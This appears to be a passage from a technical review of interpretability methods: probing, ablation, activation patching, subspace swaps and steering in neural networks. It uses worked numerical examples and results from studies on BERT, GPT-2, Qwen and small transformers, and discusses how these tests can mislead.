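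### The final answer or the next word

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering. A probe may be able to read the final answer from an activation early in this text even if the model has not yet decided on it. A model that discusses several candidates must also represent the name it is about to write, and the probe may be reading that name rather than a decision.

Han and colleagues separated the two by training two probes of the same kind at the same positions, one for the candidate the model names next and one for its final answer. They used artificial puzzles with several candidates and picked the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it hadn't yet named the right one. They kept only texts that ended in the correct answer, so the two targets always differed. Accuracy at the last layer was:

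| Model | Next candidate (%) | Chance (%) | Final answer (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 19.2 |

High accuracy at the last layer is unsurprising, because that layer has to produce the next token. But in the Qwen model, the next candidate could already be read with 91 per cent accuracy at layer 20 of 32, while accuracy for the final answer stayed close to chance at every layer tested. The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18 per cent sixteen tokens before that point, 39 per cent four tokens before and 86 per cent one token before.

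To check that the probe could find a final answer, Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct candidate to the recorded Qwen activations and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 97.5 per cent with the vector at full strength, 31.7 per cent at a tenth and 24.9 per cent at a thirtieth. Accuracy was 22.1 per cent without the added vector, so any final-answer signal of this form was weaker than a thirtieth of the added one. The probe could still miss a stronger signal in another form.

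The order reversed in another setting, where Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions with its reasoning mode on and the probe drew on all the reasoning so far. At layer 22, the probe's accuracy in predicting the final answer was 63 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common letter, compared with 23 points for the next letter mentioned. Accuracy for the final answer was already 40 points above its baseline before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 per cent of the time, so it was tracking the answer the model would give, even when that answer was wrong.

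The model, the task, the positions and the probe all differ between the two settings, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but some of the probes did not train properly. Even where a probe can read the final answer early, this doesn't show when the model decided on it. The probe may be picking up features of the question that make one answer likely before the model has settled on it. A steering test might have helped, but it failed its own check.

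### What a positive or negative reading permits

A positive result that passes these controls supports the claim that, on inputs like those tested, this kind of probe can recover the variable from this layer and position more accurately than the stated baselines can. If the trained network also beats its randomised copies, training has made the variable more accessible. Hu and colleagues write that such a finding still "leaves open whether and where that information enters the computation". In the toy network, for example, a probe could recover the number b, but the network did not use it.

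When a probe fails to find a variable, the result applies only to that probe, that position and that amount of data. In another experiment, Han and colleagues tested their probe on an artificial signal before using it to look for early answers to exam questions. The probe recovered the signal 88 per cent of the time at a tenth of full strength, but on the real activations it scored 26.6 per cent, where chance was 25. They first labelled this outcome "No Early Belief", then changed the label to "Final-Answer Signal Not Detected". The variable may also be present in a form that becomes readable only at a later layer.

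Comparing activations can rule out an effect if two runs of a standard transformer match at every position of some layer and the remaining arithmetic is the same.

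## How intervention tests separate used from unused differences

Researchers test whether a network uses information that a probe can read by changing an activation partway through a run, letting the remaining layers compute as usual, and comparing the output with that of an unchanged run. Part of an activation is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. It is sufficient if adding it to a run that lacks the behaviour produces the behaviour. Neither property implies the other, so each needs its own experiment.

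### Removing a direction

The simplest test of necessity removes one direction from an activation h. If v is a unit vector along that direction, v · h is the size of the component along it, and

h' = h − (v · h) v

is the activation without that component. For h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), v · h is 3, so h' is (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to v. To remove a whole subspace, the experimenter subtracts the components along a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span it.

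Zero is not always a neutral value. If v · h is usually close to 50, setting it to zero is a large and unusual change. Mean ablation instead sets the component to its average m over many inputs:

h' = h − (v · h − m) v

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

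The step from reading a property to removing it came with Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear probe for a property, remove the directions it uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does much better than guessing the most common label. They did this to BERT's final activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

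| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94 per cent before any information was removed. Removing part of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with 4 for the random control, so BERT uses part of speech. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet removing that information did not lower word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the drop in word-prediction accuracy after removal. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret,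 because removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 would ruin word prediction.

These figures come from text in which BERT could see every word. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, as in its training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and random removal lowered it to 57.5. A property can therefore be useless on one kind of input and slightly useful on another.

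Later work made the removal more precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two newer ones. In two of three cases, random removal did more damage than the original procedure, so by the logic of the control, those cases gave no evidence that the network used the removed information. This did not happen with either newer method.

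Removing a single probe direction, like swapping along one direction, can miss information that the network also stores along other directions, where later layers and a new probe can still read it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe on the ablated activations before interpreting an ablation result. Erasing the whole readable subspace did harm performance in the models it tested. In the pretrained models, the layer where a probe read best was never the layer where deleting its direction harmed performance most.

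### Patching and the recovery score

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting part of it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a matched prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
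3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, with one stored activation from the clean run in place of its own.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Then

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

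so the patch recovers 75 per cent of the difference between the prompts. A patch with no effect scores 0. The formula is still in use: *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies it to a model's statements of its own confidence, comparing the score of the original confidence level with the average score of the nine alternatives.

Recovery scores for different layers don't add up to 100 per cent. An activation late in the clean run already includes the effects of the earlier layers, so patching it can restore the answer even if most of the computation happened in those layers.

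A logit difference can also rise because a patch damages the model. Suppose the logits in the corrupted run are 8 for "Paris" and 9 for "Rome", and a patch lowers both to 5. The difference rises from −1 to 0, which counts as 25 per cent recovery, although the patch made "Paris" less likely relative to other words whose logits did not change. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits for this reason. They still prefer the logit difference to probability, because adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

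Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests sufficiency, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show why the results can disagree. In the first, the right answer requires clean values in both component A and component B. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing because B is still corrupted. Corrupting A alone in the clean run, however, breaks the answer. In the second circuit, a clean value in either component is enough, so restoring A repairs the answer, but corrupting A has no effect because B still works. Real networks contain both arrangements, since some attention heads depend on earlier ones and some networks have backup heads that take over when another head fails.

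The second prompt determines what a patch can test. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", an experimenter could patch in activations from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question. An Italian version of the original sentence changes the language but keeps the landmark. Patching a component that holds the landmark should affect the completion when the activations come from the Louvre prompt, but not when they come from the Italian one.

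Patching one component at a time also doesn't show whether that component's effect would be the same if another had changed, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026). They tested this on two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small by changing the earlier head and measuring the later head's effect again. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size, so the single-component measurement still held for this pair.

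### Swapping a subspace

A whole activation contains many variables, and patching it moves all of them at once. To move only one, the experimenter swaps the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace:

h_new = h_base + P (h_source − h_base)

Here P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace, h_base comes from the run under study, and h_source comes from the donor run. The swap along the energy direction in the pendulum network was the one-dimensional case.

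A probe can suggest a subspace, but it may not be the one the network uses. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the subspace from the effects of swaps. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might implement. This algorithm predicts the network's output if one variable took its value from another input. The method then searches for a rotation of the activation after which swapping in a few coordinates from that other input produces the predicted outputs.

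In a small example from the paper, a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold a rotated version of the inputs,

h_1 = 0.94 x_1 − 0.34 x_2

h_2 = 0.34 x_1 + 0.94 x_2

and it answers True if h_1 + h_2 exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If the network represents the first input separately, copying that input from the source should turn the answer to True. Copying the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), with a sum of 1.54, so the answer stays False. The variable seems not to exist. But rotating the activation back by 20 degrees recovers x_1 and x_2 as separate coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), with a sum of 1.88, and the answer is True.

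In general, with R for the rotation and D for a diagonal matrix that has ones at the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere,

h_new = Rᵀ [ (I − D) R h_base + D R h_source ]

Training adjusts R to make the predicted outputs more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Grant and colleagues describe computing this score on new pairs of inputs, because a learned rotation can overfit just as a probe can. The original method needs a separate search for the right number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number along with the rotation, and made the method practical for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

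Geiger and colleagues scored 100 per cent on a network that takes two pairs of items and returns true if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The network apparently computes whether each pair matches as an intermediate step. They also scored 100 per cent on a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, using a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. A perfect score therefore shows that the subspace controls the answer as predicted, but the network may store the information needed to compute a variable rather than the variable itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion in which a learned subspace succeeds through a pathway that is normally inactive.

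### Steering at several strengths

Steering needs no donor run. The experimenter adds a vector v to the activation at strength α:

h' = h + α v

If the predicted behaviour appears, the direction is sufficient to produce it. Testing a single strength α is not very informative, because a small α may leave the activation on its plateau and hardly change the output, while at a very large α almost any vector disrupts the output. The best evidence is a range of strengths over which the predicted behaviour becomes more common while a random vector of the same length has little effect.

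Because activations lengthen with depth, the same α is a bigger push in an early layer than in a late one. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, scale the added vector to the length of the activation:

h' = h + β ‖h‖ (v_new − v_old)

For the prompt "Paris is part of", v_old would be the direction for things that are part of France and v_new the direction for things that are part of Germany. The intervention counts as a success if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded in 56 per cent of cases across five subject areas, compared with 0.14 per cent for random directions of the same length.

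Directions that reliably identified the right category did not always steer the answer well. For the classification of living things in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right category 80 per cent of the time but steered the answer successfully only 12 per cent of the time.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applied both steering and ablation to one direction in a small Qwen model. When the model was steered from English towards Chinese at layer 18 with a strength of 5, the proportion of Chinese characters in the output was 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random vector of the same length. When the model was already writing Chinese, removing the direction in early or middle layers left the proportion near its usual 0.890, but removing it at layer 24 cut the proportion to 0.176. Later layers may be able to recover the language from the prompt, which would make the earlier copies of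 this information unnecessary.

### Controls that make a result interpretable

A changed output shows only that the intervention had some effect. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing the direction for a moral principle harms text about that principle more than text about others, and that adding the direction steers text towards that principle. Neither test had a random control, and the paper acknowledges that disturbing any stable direction might have similar effects.

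**Matched random interventions** address this problem. For steering, the random vector should have the same length as the real one, and for ablation, the random subspace should have the same number of dimensions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) studied a type of response it calls derailing. Removing one direction reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed responses.

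Removing subspaces of equal dimension can change an activation by different amounts. A random direction usually holds very little of a large activation's length, so removing it may barely alter the activation, while a probe's direction may hold much more. *From Behavior to Mechanism* gives some reassurance on this point. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, so the control intervention had an effect, but the derailing persisted.

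Features from a sparse autoencoder allow a similar comparison. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed 16 features that were both aligned with a probe and influential according to their gradients, which flipped the model's behaviour on 12.1 per cent of statements. Removing random features flipped 0.7 per cent. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1 per cent, so the model used this readable direction, despite the paper's title.

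The equivalent control for patching is **a donor prompt that differs from the original only in an irrelevant variable**. If a patch is supposed to transfer the landmark, patching from a prompt with the same landmark but a different tone should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, the patch is transferring something else or damaging the computation.

**A positive control**, an intervention that must have an effect if the experiment works, makes a negative result more credible. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. Probes predicted with about 88 per cent accuracy whether a cell broke one of the rules. Removing the probes' directions had no more effect than removing random ones. Removing one entire state at every step lowered the share of correct cells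 by 19.3 points, so the state matters and the measure can detect damage. This control does not show that removing the probes' directions removed the information about rules. Testing that would require refitting a probe after the removal.

Predicting which output should appear makes the test stricter, because breaking a network changes many answers but rarely produces the donor's answer on every trial. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows why the sign of the effect matters too. It tests a direction that marks repetition in the text, at a stage of training when a small language model does worse than chance. Removing random directions, or a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels, changed little. Removing the real direction made the model do even worse, so the direction clearly has an effect. But if it were causing the poor performance, removing it should have helped.

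### Nesting depth in bracket sequences

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared reading with intervention on a task whose correct solution is fully known. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on balanced bracket sequences such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The nesting depth is the number of open brackets, which goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example. The basic task had 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, and four harder variants had up to 40 types and a maximum depth of 18. The networks trained on these variants closed brackets correctly at least 99.8 per cent of the time when the opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

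A linear probe could recover depth from the final block's activations, explaining between 71 and 89 per cent of the variance in the harder variants. Yet removing the depth directions there did not lower accuracy.

Blocking a single attention link had a very different effect. In the second layer, a closing position gives over 98 per cent of its attention to the matching open bracket. Sharma and colleagues reduced that attention to zero by setting the link's score to minus infinity before the softmax. Accuracy fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link. This control shows that blocking a link does little harm in itself, but a random link usually carries little attention, so the two interventions don't remove equal amounts of it.

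They also tested distance, which counts the steps between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. In a network with 64-dimensional activations trained on the basic task, removing subspaces changed accuracy as follows:

| Dimensions removed | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing random directions hurt the network more than removing the probe's distance directions, so the distance directions were an unusually unimportant part of the activation. Distance was also hard to read in this network. The probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and their errors were larger than those from always guessing the average.

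The network may still use depth or distance despite these results. The probes' directions come from the end of the network, after attention has found the matching bracket, so removing them there can't affect the search. Sharma and colleagues therefore also removed the readable directions from the queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine how much attention each position gets. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They conclude that the readable directions help compute the attention routing but are not enough to produce it alone.

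They compare this drop with the weak effect of removing the same directions from the residual stream, not with the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys. Removing 8 random dimensions from the residual stream cut accuracy almost in half, so part of the drop from removing directions from the queries and keys could also be general damage.

Sharma and colleagues used patching to find the step at which the closing position receives the opening bracket's type. They changed the type of the opening bracket, then restored the clean activation at the closing position. Restoring it after the second layer's attention gave full recovery, but restoring it before gave none. They note that the architecture guarantees the full recovery, because no later step brings in information from other positions. The lack of recovery before the attention step is more informative, because it shows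 that the closing position did not yet have the bracket's type.

The mechanism varied between networks. One network trained from a different random start reached similar accuracy but did the matching in the first layer. In a further test with simple English sentences, blocking the link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. In the fourth, the experimenters had to block it in both layers.

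### Converting numbers to another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used donors with irrelevant differences to test what one attention route carries. They trained ten-layer transformers to write a number N in base B and report the digit at position D, counting from zero at the right. In base 16, the number 255 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 for D = 0 and for D = 1. The formula is

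answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. Three networks averaged 99.83 per cent on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

The formula suggests that a network might compute B^D, then N / B^D, and then the remainder. A linear probe recovered N / B^D from the activation at the position of D with an R² of 0.96, which seemed to support this. But probes could also read the intermediate quantities quite well from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

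Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the answer positions to the position of D. Accuracy fell to 73 per cent when they blocked it in the first two layers and to 32 per cent when they blocked it in all ten. Blocking it only in the last six layers had almost no effect.

Next they patched the route by giving the answer positions the keys and values that the position of D had in a donor run, and left everything else unchanged. When the donor had the same N and B but a different D, patching only the second layer changed 67.6 per cent of answers to the donor's answer. The figure ranged from 42.7 to 81.1 per cent across the three networks. About a quarter of the answers did not change, so other layers must carry some of the information.

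To find out what the route carries, they patched it in every layer with three kinds of donor. Suppose the original prompt asks for digit 1 of 255 in base 16, where N / B^D is 15.9 and the answer is 15. For a donor with N = 200, N / B^D is 12.5 and the answer is 12. If the answer positions used a value of N / B^D from this route, the patch should turn 15 into 12. The results were:

| What differs in the donor | Original answer (%) | Donor's answer (%) |
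|---|---|---|
| N only | 100 | 0 |
| B only | 100 | 0 |
| D only | 0 | 99.84 |

The route therefore carries the digit position but not the quotient, although a probe can read the quotient where the route begins. The success with D is also a positive control for the failures with N and B, because it shows that the same patch on the same prompts can change the answer.

Darade and Thorat limit their conclusion to this route. They searched for the attention links the networks need and found mostly separate paths for N, B and D, which meet only at the answer positions. Keeping about a fifth of the possible links preserved 93.4 per cent accuracy. They did not work out how the answer positions combine the three numbers, so the networks may still compute something like the quotient there.

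### Counting objects in images

In the bracket and base-conversion studies, readable information had less effect than a probe would suggest. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also found information that had more effect than a probe would suggest. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. The transformer divides an image into patches and keeps an activation for each, plus a summary activation, called the CLS token, that collects information for the final answer.

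They made pairs of images, one with objects A and B and another with only A, and moved activations between the two runs. In early layers, inserting B's activation changed the model's count from 1 to 2, as expected. More surprisingly, in the middle layers, moving A's activation from the two-object run to the one-object run also changed the count from 1 to 2, even though A looks the same in both images. The opposite move changed it from 2 to 1. So A's activation must have carried some information about the rest of the image, yet at these layers a linear probe could recover the count from an object's activation only poorly.

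Probes read the count from the object activations in the final layers with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information from the objects to the CLS token in the middle layers and has stopped by the end.

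The architecture explains part of this pattern. After the last attention step, an object's activation cannot affect the answer, however much information a probe can decode from it. The result for the middle layers is more informative, but the probe and the patch tested different things there. The probe had to identify one of ten counts from a single activation, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. A rough signal that the image contains more than one object could do that without specifying the exact count.

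Results from images with more objects fit this explanation. When the original image had three objects and the altered one had only the rectangle, restoring the rectangle's activation raised the count from 1 to 2 and never to 3. Huang and Chang tested 20 image pairs on one trained network, so it is unclear how common such hard-to-read but influential activations are.

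## How intervention tests can mislead

An intervention test can give a false positive, where the output changes as predicted even though the information has no effect in ordinary runs. It can also give a false negative, where the output stays the same even though the network uses the information.

### A patch that works through an unused direction

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how swapping a subspace can produce the donor's answer without touching the part of the network that normally carries it. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

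h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 h_2 + h_3

The first unit varies with the input but has an outgoing weight of zero, so it never affects the output. The second is called dormant because it could affect the output but is zero for every input. The third carries the number.

With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the donor, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We swap the component along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two units equally. This component is 0.71 in the base and 3.54 in the donor. Adding the difference times v to the base activations gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's output.

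Swapping the third unit also gives 5, so we can't tell from the output alone which swap acts on the real pathway. But after the swap along v, the third unit still holds 1, and the second holds 2, a value it never has on any input. Swapping the first unit alone doesn't change the output because its weight is zero, and neither does swapping the second, because it is 0 in both runs. Swapping along v, which mixes these two units, does change the output because it turns a difference in the first unit into activity in the second.

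Intervention tests can easily mislead when applied to feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix that turns them into 768. Activations can therefore vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the layer's output. The same matrix can also write to directions that earlier attention heads use to send information to later ones, even if it normally doesn't.

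Makelov and colleagues found a real case in sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go to a store and the text continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small should complete it with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn one direction for the signal in that part and another in the residual stream after the layer. They then measured how much patching along each direction reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction of 100 per cent means that the average difference is zero.

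| What they patched | Feed-forward part of layer 8 (%) | Residual stream after layer 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its unused part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The direction in the feed-forward layer seemed to account for nearly half of the logit difference. Yet replacing the layer's whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in both checks. Every earlier component that affects a position writes to that position's residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there.

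The same algebra applies to fact editing, where researchers change a layer's weights to make a model, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues show that a common editing method is roughly equivalent to intervening along one direction of the layer's activations. The intervention lost almost all its effect when they removed the unused part of that direction. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact, which may explain earlier findings that editing worked in such layers.

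Both checks take little compute for a feed-forward layer. Patching the whole activation takes one more run per pair of prompts, and removing the unused part takes a matrix decomposition. The second check is harder in the residual stream, because later components together read every direction of it. Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that three particular attention heads don't read. They knew which heads to choose only because others had already analysed this task.

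### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the unused part of a direction can also lead to rejecting a correct one. In the copying network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing that part leaves the shorter vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the full direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the shorter vector moves it only to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

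This counterexample works only if the vector stays short, but patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the vector becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45). The patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The check still isn't useful here, because the network has only one output. Removing the unused part of the mixed direction therefore leaves the same line as it does for the correct direction, and the mixed direction passes too.

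Wu and colleagues' broader argument does not depend on the example. Earlier layers determine how activations vary, and activations can vary along directions that later layers ignore. A genuine representation can therefore have a large unused part, which Wu and colleagues regard as a fact about geometry rather than an illusion. In the copying network, a rotation of the hidden units can swap the roles of the mixed direction and the third unit, as both papers acknowledge. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to combine a feed-forward layer's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

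Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The feed-forward direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend using the logit difference because several components contribute to the answer, and three contributions of this size would together change it. In their experiments on facts, however, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce that donor's answer.

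The two groups agree on where GPT-2 stores the signal. In Wu and colleagues' own search, intervening on a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed 70 per cent of answers, while intervening on one in the feed-forward activations changed 4 per cent. They still disagree about whether an explanation of how the network computes should include a pathway that only an intervention can activate. Such a pathway does not help explain why two ordinary runs differ. In the copying network, the difference in the first unit affects neither run's output, even though a patch can use that difference to change the output.

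### States the network never reaches

No input produces the patched activation (3, 2, 1), so it is off-distribution. Grant and colleagues show that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. They prove that, for any shape except a box aligned with the axes, swapping entries between enough pairs of points will produce a point outside the shape.

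When measured, three common intervention methods all moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations from a sparse autoencoder's features, and swapping a learned subspace.

An intervention that creates an unnatural combination of values does not always mislead. Suppose a network uses only the sign of a variable b, which is about 1 when another variable a is low and about 5 when a is high. Setting b to about 1 in a run where a is high creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same. The change lies in the behavioural null space, and Grant and colleagues consider it harmless to a claim about which variables determine the output.

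They call an off-distribution state pernicious if it produces an effect through a pathway that natural inputs never use. Their example has three units that read a four-number activation:

u_1 = max(0, 0.75 h_1 + 0.25 h_2 + 0.5 h_4 − 0.5)

u_2 = max(0, h_2 − 0.5)

u_3 = max(0, h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − h_4)

The network answers A if any unit is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the B activations turns both answers into A:

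| Activation | u_1 | u_2 | u_3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

In the first B case, the answer changes only because of u_3, which is zero for every natural activation. So although the intervention produces the predicted answer, it gives no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

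Grant and colleagues suggest moving each patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and checking whether the effect survives. Here the effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that the patch worked by leaving the natural range. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and the network answers B there too. The check therefore also rejects the patch on the second B activation, even though that patch worked through u_1, a unit that natural A inputs use. A more direct check is to look for units that are active after a patch but never on natural inputs. This requires a large set of natural activations, and it is less clear-cut in the many networks whose units are rarely exactly zero.

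Ablation can cause similar problems. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds from singing because it disrupted circuits downstream. Birds with permanent damage to the same region soon sang again.

To keep patched activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when learning which subspace to swap. They take natural activations whose variables have the values that the swap is meant to produce, and average them. If ĥ is the patched activation and c is this average, the penalty is

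½ ‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

The penalty is low when the two vectors are close and point the same way. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, giving the penalty a small weight brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less successful. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions to 0.007, from 0.032 with training on the output alone, while about 99.8 per cent of swaps succeeded. The learned subspaces also worked better on classes left out of training.

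The penalty needs labelled natural examples of every combination that a swap creates, so it can't help with combinations that never occur naturally. It also reduces both harmless and harmful deviations, and even a small remaining deviation can still activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Distributed alignment search rotates the activations to find a subspace, which is a linear operation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if nonlinear maps are allowed, one can align any network with any algorithm under reasonable assumptions, so we then learn nothing about the network from a perfect score.

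An invented example shows how this can happen. A network receives 2, 3, 4 or 9 and reports whether the number is even. Someone claims that it first computes P, whether the number is prime, and Q, whether the number is both prime and even, or neither. According to the claim, the network then answers "even" if P and Q have the same truth value.

| Number | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | even |
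| 3 | yes | no | odd |
| 4 | no | no | even |
| 9 | no | yes | odd |

A lookup table can map each of the network's four activations to values of P and Q. Copying P from 3 into 4 gives P = yes and Q = no, which the table maps back to the activation for 3. The network then outputs "odd", as the claimed algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, but the network may have computed nothing about primes, because the lookup table supplied that information.

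Allowing only linear maps makes this harder, but relies on the assumption that networks store variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity is acceptable for a given gain in accuracy. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights is a partial safeguard. If the map scores equally well on the random network, its success on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. This check roughly doubles the computation needed for the search.

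### Networks that compensate

Removing a component that a network uses may have little effect, because later components can compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer during factual recall, another compensated. They were surprised to see this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful.

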